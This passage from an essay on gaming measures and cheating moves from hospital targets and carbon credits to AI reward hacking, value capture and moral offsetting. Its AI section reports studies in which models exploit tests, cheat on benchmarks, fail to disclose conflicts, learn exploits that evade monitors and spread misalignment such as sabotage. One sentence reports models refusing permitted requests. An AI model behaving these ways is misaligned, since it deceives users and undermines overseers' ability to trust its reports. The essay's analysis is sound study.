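Bypass patients in the two states became healthier, by about 4–5% on this measure relative to other states, while heart attack patients as a group did not. A patient's chance of having a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but only healthier patients received the extra operations. Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, a large increase given that the rate for all heart attack patients was about 9%. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since mortality among these sicker patients rose by 0.82 percentage points in one version of the analysis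 but showed no clear change in the other.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had a bypass, they found that deaths within a year *fell* by about one percentage point, much as earlier studies had reported. They think this was because the patients were healthier to begin with. Surgeons may also have improved. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that Chen and Meinecke, like Dranove and colleagues, found both selection and better quality when report cards were public.

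Only two states adopted these report cards, so the study's results could be due to some change in those states other than publication, although the main results held when the researchers compared the two states only with neighboring ones. The study also covers at most the first four years, which may be too short for bad surgeons to give up bypass surgery or for others to get better at it.

It also doesn't show that surgeons were consciously protecting their scores. Some surveys suggest they were. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons reported that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. But sicker patients also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, even though the report cards did not cover that procedure. A doctor who cared only about her bypass score would have had no reason to withhold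 angioplasty, and might have offered it more often to the patients she refused to operate on. Publishing the report cards may have made hospitals more cautious about risky treatment in general, in which case some of the harm came from misplaced caution.

Surgeons who refused sick patients apparently broke no rule, since a surgeon may decline to operate and often should. But if they refused patients for the sake of a score, they wronged those patients, as well as colleagues who accepted difficult cases and looked worse for it. There was still some good, because teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients, who may have had the most to gain from skilled care. Healthier patients also had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure.

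Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness rather than only for those who have an operation. A hospital can't improve that figure just by refusing to operate. Pennsylvania later introduced this kind of report card for heart attacks.

### The four-hour target

From the end of 2004, hospitals in the English health service were supposed to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target was meant to end long waits, which are miserable and can be dangerous.

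Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, reviewed official figures, surveys and inquiries into targets of this kind. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004. But there were also reports that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance, and that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours of coming in. Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the improvement came from these tactics.

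Economists later found that the four-hour target had saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye noticed that an unusual number of patients left emergency departments just before four hours. They estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without that spike, and used the difference to calculate the target's effects. Affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and their mortality was about 14% lower. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital, some perhaps only to meet the target, but the researchers think the shorter waits explain the lower mortality. Their results depend on the estimated distribution being right, which nobody can check directly.

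These tactics all served the same target, and hospitals could use them without recording a false time, but they differ morally. Bringing in extra staff for one week helped the patients who came that week, though it misled officials about the other weeks. Cancelling operations helped emergency patients but left people who had been waiting for surgery worse off. Keeping someone in an ambulance helped only the managers, and it could delay help for someone else who needed that ambulance.

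Officials later closed the ambulance loophole by starting the clock when the crew handed the patient over or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrived, whichever came first. The government also lowered the target to 95% in 2010. That gave doctors more room to keep a patient longer for a good medical reason, but it didn't change the incentive to hurry someone out at three hours and 55 minutes.

### Why the kind of gaming matters

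Falsifying a record is the easiest kind of gaming to call cheating, because schemes nearly always have a rule against it, but it is not always the most harmful kind. A false waiting time may leave the patient no worse off and do harm only later, when officials rely on the figure. A surgeon who keeps accurate records can do much more harm by turning away a patient she could have saved.

Choosing easier cases is harder to condemn in any particular instance, because a surgeon can usually give a medical reason for refusing a patient, and it may be her real reason. Dranove and colleagues detected selection across two states, but they couldn't tell from their data which refusals were honest.

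Creating a problem is harder to explain innocently, at least when the increase is as sudden as it was in Russia. But an auditor who checks only what the measure counts may find nothing wrong, because the factory really did destroy the gas. To discover the gaming, the auditor has to ask why there was so much gas to destroy. Schemes that reward people for solving problems seem especially vulnerable to this, because the reward grows with the size of the problem.

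Closing one of these routes can make another more tempting. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required the countries that joined it to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. A factory gains nothing by making extra gas under this rule, but it can save money by venting the gas and reporting that it was burned. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) estimates from atmospheric measurements that the world emitted about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, down from a peak of about 17,300 in 2019 but five times what countries had reported for 2021. Factories may have measured badly or left some sources out, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. But according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, the amounts that countries report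 destroying are "taken at the face value", so a factory that did lie would have little reason to expect to be caught.

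## Can an AI system that games its objective be said to cheat?

Hospital managers and factory owners know what a death or a tonne of gas is, and usually why somebody is counting, but a computer program can game a measure without knowing either. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and the training strengthens whatever leads to a higher numerical reward. Here the reward was the game's score, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored about 20% more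 on average than human players.

The boat is an old example and far simpler than current AI systems, but people still use it to explain *specification gaming*, in which an AI system satisfies its stated objective without achieving the intended result. Researchers also call this reward hacking.

It would be odd to call the boat program a cheat. Nobody had given it a rule against circling, and it could not have understood one. Hospital C's doctors broke no written term either, but they knew what the fund was trying to buy. The program did not know the game was supposed to be a race, so it could not have acted in bad faith.

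### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, many from the researchers who saw it happen. They separate flaws in the score from flaws in the environment, the simulated or physical world the program acts in. The boat's score was flawed because it rewarded something other than racing. The score was also flawed in a contest based on NetHack, a game where the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon. Many programs stayed near the entrance killing monsters, which earned points but brought them no closer to the amulet.

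In a game of hide-and-seek, by contrast, the researchers rewarded simulated players for hiding or for finding the hiders, which was the behavior they wanted. The flaw was in the physics software, whose bugs let players get past barriers meant to stop them.

Exploiting the environment looks more like cheating, because the program gets around a restriction. But a boxer who shot his opponent, as in Suits's example, would know he was breaking a rule. The designers of the hide-and-seek game relied on simulated walls instead of a rule to restrict the players, so when the walls failed, the players had no rule to break. Dharna and colleagues observe that people respect many unstated limits through common sense, while an AI agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented".

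The same behavior can also be classed as a flaw in the environment or a flaw in the score, depending on how researchers fix it. In an experiment with the combat game StarCraft II, programs found a way to hand their armies over to the game's built-in software, which fought the battles for them. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the environment. They would have classed it as a flaw in the score if the researchers had penalized the programs instead. The distinction helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it can't establish whether anybody did wrong.

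Some cases look like deception. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked more successful. The hand learned to move so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A soccer player who dives also creates a false appearance, but he knows that a referee is watching. The robot had no notion of a viewer, and the training strengthened the movements that people approved of.

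Dharna and colleagues even use the word "cheating" for an electronic circuit. Two researchers used a process modeled on evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal of its own, but the result instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. If a circuit can cheat, then cheating just means succeeding in a way nobody wanted, without implying wrongdoing.

### Does a cheat have to understand the rule?

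A chess beginner who moves a knight the wrong way to capture a queen breaks a rule to gain an advantage. But if she thinks knights move that way, she has made a mistake and has not cheated. So a cheat must not only intend to gain an advantage, as Green requires, but also have some grasp of the rule.

Someone can cheat without understanding the rule's purpose. A child who peeks at her opponent's cards is cheating even if she can't explain why card games forbid it. Knowing the purpose matters more when someone follows the rule's wording, as hospital B's managers did.

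The boat program understood neither a rule nor a purpose. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write and run computer programs, can at least describe both. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 model and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). After o3 produced a plan to exploit the scoring of a programming task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended, so it did not always recognize them as exploits.

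METR also tried adding different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports the results. The model planned an exploit in 80% of attempts with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few attempts, a difference of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance, but the instructions clearly didn't stop the behavior. This task was unusually tempting, however. Across one of METR's larger sets of tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in only 0.7% of attempts.

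A model's answer afterwards is imperfect evidence of what it recognized when it acted. A person can act thoughtlessly and see that it was wrong as soon as somebody asks. METR had some evidence from the time of the act because it examined o3's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The notes contained reasoning about exploits much like that in o3's answers. METR also suggests that a model might treat the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, it might be more like the pickleball player who invented the Ernie than like Rosie Ruiz.

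### Gaming in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether this behavior extends beyond programming. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings in which a model has the opportunity to do this.

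| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a link for rating the service more often with friendly customers than with angry ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
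| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Multiple choice, with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the model has been told will score highly |
| Multiple choice, with a reward for bad conduct | Choosing a harmful or otherwise undesirable action because it brings a high reward |

Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Newer models have since replaced all three. The most informative result came from comparing four pairs of models, where developers had made the second model in each pair by giving the first more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model always gamed the objective more often, with relative increases of 32% to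 170%. The increase was much larger in the programming settings than in the others, perhaps because so much of the training consists of programming problems. Letting a model reason for longer also raised the rate slightly.

The settings differ in how much they resemble cheating. A model that invents a summary of a missing article misleads anyone who relies on it. But a model that picks a wrong answer after being told it scores highest may be following a reasonable reading of what the user wants. In the customer service setting, nobody can identify a particular conversation as gaming because the evidence is a difference in rates, a difficulty researchers also had with New York's heart surgeons.

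Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may not make clear what the model should do. They note that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the objective, which suggests that models could work out the right behavior. When they told models not to use the exploit being measured, the rate of gaming fell, though not to zero, for every model except Sonnet 3.7, which had started low.

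### Models that seem to know better

For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also said they would accept a task when all its tests passed, so no honest solution could do everything they asked. By their definition, two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts and models from Qwen and DeepSeek in 69% and 65%. The three models that cheated recognized the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

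The follow-up makes those figures less damning. Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over a test that contradicted it, and none of the 280 further attempts involved cheating. Many of the models had probably been choosing between two conflicting instructions and had wrongly guessed which one mattered more. That is closer to misreading a contract than to breaking it. It doesn't excuse their failure to mention the conflict, because an honest contractor who noticed one would ask about it or at least report what she had done.

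For this reason, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids obviously impossible tasks. It tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, on difficult assignments where they have a chance to find the answers. It counts an agent as cheating if it breaches an expectation of honest work, even an unstated one. For example, reading an existing proof is fine if a user just wants help with some mathematics, but it is cheating if the user is testing whether the agent can prove the result itself. This is close to D'Agostino's idea that a game has an ethos as well as written rules.

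By this standard, all nine current agents they compared cheated. Overall scores ranged from about 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Each score averages ten kinds of task, including one that measures flattery rather than cheating attempts, so it is only a rough guide to how often an agent would cheat in ordinary use. The agents' sensitivity to context is more relevant here. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked the agents to demonstrate chess ability with other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs. The agents apparently took some account of the task's purpose.

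In another task, a user asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. The agent wrote in its reasoning that using a colleague's submitted work would misrepresent those abilities, and that it shouldn't look at the work. In its next step, it opened the colleague's file. If a person did this, it would be a clear case of weakness of will, and most people would readily call her a cheat.

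But a model that can explain a rule's purpose can still break a good rule or enforce a pointless one. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the time, including in cases where their answers discussed why the rule had lost its force.

It is also unclear what a model gains by cheating. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, and was presumably repeating habits rewarded in training. It also had no competitors there to put at a disadvantage, though some of Phan and colleagues' tasks do describe a contest against other players. The developer may benefit from an inflated score, but that would make the model at most an altruistic cheat, the kind that Green finds puzzling.

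People disagree about whether models intend anything. Ozer and Nti borrow theories of crime to predict what models will do, but they don't claim that models feel temptation or are offenders. In a modest sense, a system intends a result if it makes plans to achieve it and changes them when something gets in the way. By that standard, recent models do intend to score highly. Rogero describes agents that were using leaked answers and looked for another source when developers blocked the one in use.

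If this modest sense of intention is enough, then Opus 5 cheated in the protein task, because it recognized what the assignment ruled out and did it anyway to get a better result. On any reasonable account, the boat program did not cheat, and many of the models in Ozer and Nti's first experiment are doubtful cases. If intention also requires caring about the outcome, or having something to lose, nobody has shown that any current model qualifies.

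### When the label changes the result

Researchers have practical reasons to care about what counts as cheating, whatever philosophers decide. One comes from a study published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to use the exploits. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), they then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming tests, such as sabotaging AI safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*.

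MacDiarmid and colleagues then told models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. These models still exploited the tests, but the other misbehavior mostly did not appear. This technique is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had used a version of it in a different kind of training. They explicitly asked for the bad behavior, and the models learned less of it.

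This could be read as a finding about cheating, since the models did much the same thing in both cases but had permission in only one. A child who copies from the answer book against her teacher's instructions may come to think of herself as dishonest and go on to lie about other things, while a child told to use the book learns only how to use it. Perhaps a model likewise learns something about what kind of agent it is from whether its behavior was allowed.

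Other evidence weakens this reading. Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with a smaller, openly available model, and found that inoculated models behaved about as well as models that had never learned the exploits. But they report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the technique gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The same paper cites research that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. It also cites a finding that statements similar in form to an inoculation prompt can trigger misbehavior even if they mean the opposite. If a model understood the permission as a person would, a statement with the opposite meaning should not have this effect.

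Before teaching a model to exploit tests, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, for instance because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to exploit tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. So although permitting exploits in a particular task sometimes prevents misbehavior from spreading, teaching a model to approve of them in general apparently doesn't.

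Labeling behavior as cheating also affects measurements of what a model can do. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. The estimate varied greatly depending on how METR counted the attempts it had labeled as cheating.

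| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats skill at getting around a test as skill at the work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

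METR wanted to measure how long a task the model could complete, so it had to decide whether each success showed that the model could do the work. It could do this without deciding whether the model was to blame. Similarly, a fund that discovered what hospital C was doing could remove C's four patients from the count before judging the doctors.

Even so, the people who apply the label have to make choices. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks with contradictory tests, uses an automated judge that is instructed to answer "cheating" if it isn't sure. That may be sensible for catching every case, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whom to accuse. In its 2025 tests, METR also counted a model's attempts to read answers that did not exist, though it admitted that this might not really be cheating.

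### Blaming the designer, blaming the system

A designer can't fairly be blamed just because her objective was imperfect. The people who chose the reward for the boat that went round in circles were the obvious ones to criticize, but Dharna and colleagues are a little reluctant to blame them, because experienced researchers expect most rewards to have loopholes. The theorems on proxies support this reluctance, since they suggest that a simplified objective will rarely be safe against everything a system might do.

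But if designers expect loopholes, they have less excuse for relying on an objective they haven't tested, or for carrying on after they have seen it fail. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash in early July 2026 revealed it. People at OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and decided to continue training. Within days the models were misusing the same system again, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on their tests.

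Designers also influence how strongly a system is inclined to look for exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reinforcement learning, and in Ozer and Nti's experiment, a single sentence from the people setting the task prevented it.

The case for blaming the system is that nobody can list every dishonest way to complete a task, and we don't expect employers to do so for their employees. If an employee understands what her employer wants, explains why a shortcut would be dishonest and then takes it, she can't blame a gap in the instructions. Opus 5 did something very similar in the protein task. The task alone can't be responsible either, because the two Claude models never cheated on assignments where GPT-5.6 Sol usually did.

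That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the models differ largely as a result of how their developers trained them. We do blame people, who didn't choose their upbringing either, but partly because they can understand the complaint, accept that they owe somebody something and try to put it right. A model can write an apology, but it is much less clear that the apology reflects any acceptance of responsibility or will change how the model behaves in its next task.

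Developers can penalize a model in training, but this may not work the way blame is supposed to. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalize a model for each exploit a monitor detects, the model may learn subtler exploits that the monitor misses. Punishment can also teach people to hide their misconduct, though we hope it gives them a reason to stop. METR suggested using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring and then repairing them, without penalizing the model.

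For now, it makes more sense to hold the developers responsible, along with anyone who relies on a system's reports after seeing that they are unreliable. We can still call some of what these systems do cheating, since they recognize a rule and break it to get a better result. A user who pays for a working program and receives one that only passes its tests has a complaint either way.

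## Can people cheat at a goal they set for themselves?

The surgeon who resolved to save 50 lives, and used four routine operations to reach that number, had no fund or rival to answer to. A simpler case is a woman who decides to walk 10,000 steps a day for the sake of her heart. At eleven at night her pedometer reads 8,500, so she sits on the sofa and shakes it until it reads 10,000. Like the hospitals, she has gamed the measure, because she deliberately raised the count without doing anything for her heart. Many people would say that she cheated, but it is hard to say whom she cheated.

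People can also lose sight of a goal while keeping an honest count, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this happens to many of us.

### When the count takes over

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative who went on a long European vacation with two old friends, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was simply clearer than anything else they cared about.

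John and Shelley really walked, so they were not gaming anything. If they had only wanted a high number on the display, they could have sat still and shaken their wrists.

Nguyen calls what happened to them *value capture*, and defines it by three conditions. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her setting, often an institution, presents her with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life, without her adapting it. Value capture resembles surrogation, where people mistake a measure for the goal, but a captured person need not be confused about what she values. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge every paper she writes by its citation count.

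Nguyen draws partly on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, they pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions the sociologists studied seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. Nguyen acknowledges that employers look at the rankings too, which makes it difficult to tell capture from prudence here. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, may be a better example. Its committee warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, and no concrete reward depended on it, but governments still became very keen to climb it.

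Nguyen names three possible harms of value capture. It might weaken people's control over their own values, explicit values might be too crude to express what people care about, or standardized values might fit particular people badly. He is undecided about the loss of control, since we get most of our values from parents, friends and culture anyway. In this paper he argues only that standardized values fit badly.

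Nguyen's argument relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that people learn which goals suit them by trying them out. If a goal leaves someone bored and listless, she has reason to change it. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of completing harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. When he looked for elegant climbs instead and tried to do them with control, he came home restored. People cannot adjust an institution's metric this way, for example by setting a Fitbit to count only the steps they enjoyed, because the metric has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it.

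Nguyen accepts that the benefits sometimes outweigh these drawbacks. Many people buy a Fitbit hoping it will take over their motivation, because they know they won't exercise otherwise. He insists only that their consent doesn't make the goal fit them any better.

He also exempts people who use a metric as a proxy and keep it under "full reflective control". Someone might aim at a step count for a few months, then ask whether her body works better and she feels less clumsy. She would keep, change or drop the target depending on the answers. This is a personal version of Neth's advice to pursue a good proxy until things start getting worse. But Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten about both.

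### Who has a complaint about the pedometer?

The woman on the sofa seems to have wronged nobody. She wanted exercise, didn't get it, and pretended she had. Like the surgeon, she had no rival, and she was free to change the rule. She could have lowered the target to 8,500 at eleven o'clock with a clear conscience.

But she didn't lower the target, and that makes shaking the pedometer look worse than giving up, even though her heart is in the same state either way. Perhaps she broke a commitment to herself. But someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, and here she is both people. She can release herself whenever she likes, and a promise she can cancel at will does not seem to bind her at all. She never did release herself, because she wanted the satisfaction of meeting the target. That explains why shaking the pedometer is different from changing the rule, but it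 doesn't show that she owed anyone 1,500 steps, only that she was fooling herself.

Someone who games her own goal may still harm herself. Nguyen follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in thinking that people need policies in order to act consistently over time. One of Nguyen's own policies is "Exercise every day until I start to get that pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling", which is hard to game because shaking a step counter won't produce the feeling. Another allows him cocktails before six only when he really, really, really needs one, and he can easily bend it because he judges the need himself. So anyone who makes rules for herself has to choose between precise ones that she can satisfy without serving their purpose and vague ones that she can interpret in her own favor. If she does either too often, her resolutions will stop affecting what she does, just as they would if she openly ignored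 them.

At seventy, with a bad heart, she could reasonably be annoyed with her younger self for skipping the walks, but she could be just as annoyed if her younger self had skipped them and admitted it. The shaking adds a false record. Suppose she looks through her log in the spring to see whether 10,000 steps a day has helped her sleep, which is the kind of review that reflective control requires. She has forgotten which days she faked, concludes that walking does nothing for her, and gives it up. Her earlier self has then misled her, much as hospital D's managers misled the fund.

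The later self has this complaint because she relied on the number, and other people may rely on it too. If the woman's doctor uses the log to set her dose of a heart drug, she has deceived the doctor and may get the wrong dose. If sponsors give a charity a cent for every step, she has taken their money under false pretenses. If her employer offers an extra week's vacation to whoever walks the most, she has cheated her colleagues on Green's account, if the contest has a fair rule requiring real steps. Unlike with a private goal, however, other people rely on the count in all these cases, so she can't cancel the target at eleven o'clock without telling anybody.

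This seems to me the most convincing account of when gaming a self-set measure is wrong. If nobody relies on the number, not even the woman herself later, then "she cheated herself" just means that she missed out on something and kept herself from noticing.

### Scores people choose for the struggle

A game also gives people a number to pursue, but players pursue it for a different reason. Nguyen distinguishes a game's goal from a player's purpose. In charades the goal is to win, while the purpose may be to make fools of ourselves among friends. In *The Score* (2026), he writes, "We adopt the goal in order to experience the process" (quoted in Rothfeld, 2026, *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*). He calls this *striving play*, and contrasts it with *achievement play*, in which the player wants the victory itself.

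Someone who plays solitaire for the challenge defeats the score's only purpose if she peeks under the cards. Her case differs slightly from the walker's. The walker would welcome an easier way to a healthy heart, but shaking a pedometer isn't one. Peeking is a very effective way to finish a game of solitaire, but it removes the challenge she was playing for.

A striving player does have to try to win. Rothman's *Is Life a Game?*, a New Yorker review of the book, retells Nguyen's story about a friend whose ten-year-old son was beating him at Monopoly. The game dragged on until the father discovered that the boy was secretly slipping money back to him so the winning would last longer. Green would presumably not call this cheating, since the boy broke the rules to his own disadvantage. The father still has a mild complaint, because he thought he was in a real contest. If he had also been passing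 money back, neither would have had anything to struggle against.

*The Score* keeps much the same definition of value capture but places the idea in a longer history. In a Prospect interview, *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), Nguyen explains that he had meant to write about algorithms and gamification, the practice of adding points and rankings to activities that are not games. He came to see these as the latest stage of a 400-year process in which bureaucracies have turned more and more of life into data. He calls the difference between what is important and what bureaucracies can easily track "the gap". He also stresses that scores have benefits as well as drawbacks.

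The book's central question is why scores are so liberating in games and so deadening elsewhere. Nguyen told Johnson in an interview for the audiobook company Audible that part of the answer is that players can choose and change their scoring systems, while people who guide their lives by a metric are stuck with it. On this view the walker is somewhere in between, because she chose her target and can drop it but can't change what the pedometer counts.

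I doubt that the freedom to change a score protects people as much as this suggests. Nguyen chose to climb, and no institution forced the difficulty grades on him. He still wanted the next grade so badly that his climbing got worse, and it took another climber's remark to make him pay attention to the movement again.

### Paying for a wrong

Some people keep a private account of their conduct, with good deeds as credits and wrongs as debts. *Moral offsetting* takes this idea literally. A person does something wrong and pays to prevent a larger wrong elsewhere.

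Suppose a landlord owes a departing tenant a $500 deposit and keeps it on a false pretext. The landlord then gives $300 to a legal charity, which on average uses that sum to stop other landlords from wrongly keeping $1,500. The table compares this with two other things the landlord could have done.

| What the landlord does | Change in her own money | Change in tenants' money overall |
|---|---|---|
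| Returns the deposit, gives nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Keeps the deposit, gives $300 | +$200 | +$1,000 |
| Returns the deposit, gives $300 | −$300 | +$1,500 |

A defender of offsetting can point out that tenants as a group are $1,000 better off than if the landlord had returned the deposit and given nothing. Most people would not blame her for that, so the defender can ask why they should blame her for doing something that leaves tenants better off. The defender can add that people will keep doing some wrongs whatever anyone tells them, and that it is better if they also pay for some good.

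The defense is stronger when the harm and the remedy affect the same people. If a driver emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and immediately pays for the removal of another tonne, and the removal is real, nobody faces a warmer climate because of her. She can claim to have avoided a wrong rather than made up for one. Many carbon credits fail this condition because they represent no real reduction.

The landlord cannot say this, because the tenant whose deposit she kept gets nothing from the charity's work. All of the good also came from her gift, which she could have made without keeping his money. If she couldn't have afforded it otherwise, then she gave away $300 that belonged to him.

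Critics can also ask which wrongs can be offset. If this calculation justifies keeping a tenant's deposit, it is hard to see why a similar one would not justify killing one person and paying to prevent two murders. A defender of offsetting will want to rule that out, perhaps by allowing offsets only for minor wrongs, but she needs a reason for the limit. The obvious reason is that benefits to other people do not cancel a victim's claim, and the tenant has such a claim too, though a much smaller one.

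Another problem is that the landlord keeps her own account. She can game this self-set measure by counting a donation she would have made anyway, accepting the charity's most optimistic estimate, or leaving out small wrongs. But correcting the account would not help the tenant, because the landlord could record every entry accurately, follow her own rule exactly, and still owe him $500.

### Do people spend their good deeds?

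Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for a tendency to behave worse after behaving well, as if the good deed had earned permission. In a typical experiment, some participants do or recall something good while others do something neutral, and then everyone gets a chance to be generous or selfish. If licensing is common, many people may be keeping something like a private moral account without realizing it.

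The best recent evidence is *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. Before correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations. But the average was 0.26 in published results and only 0.02 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding no effect often went unpublished. When the researchers averaged 36 statistical models, 32 of which adjust for this bias, the overall effect disappeared. They give the corrected figure as −0.08 in one place and −0.02 in another, and either would mean that good deeds made people very slightly better behaved, if anything.

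They then separated the results according to whether other people could see what participants did.

| Were participants observed? | Number of results | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 11 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. Once someone has impressed an observer, they can behave a little worse without losing the observer's respect. This is plausible, but the figure of 0.51 comes from only 546 participants, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments with observers may also have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded. Rotella and colleagues regard the evidence about self-image as inconclusive because few of the experiments set out to test it.

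The corrected results give little support, at least when nobody is watching, to a critic of offsetting who worries that the landlord's donation will make her more willing to keep the next deposit. They also count against the idea that people generally treat their good deeds as private credit that excuses later bad ones, because that credit should count just as much when nobody is watching.

People do seem to build up moral credit with an audience. *Licensing via Credentials*, which reports a replication of a well-known 2001 experiment, cites evidence that people who expect to do something morally dubious first establish their good character, sometimes exaggerating it. If so, they are gaming a measure that other people use to decide whom to trust, and those people have the same complaint as the sponsors who paid for steps nobody walked.

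## Which conclusions of utilitarianism look like exploited loopholes?

On a utilitarian view, total well-being is the good itself and, unlike a pedometer's count, serves no further purpose. Critics have still found ways to raise the total that seem to closely resemble what hospitals B and C did. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that many classic objections to utilitarianism reappear in AI research, especially as reward hacking.

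Critics of utilitarianism are attacking different versions of it. Utilitarians have to decide what well-being consists of, whose well-being counts, and how to combine it into one figure. Each answer has its own awkward consequences, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

### Counting people in and out

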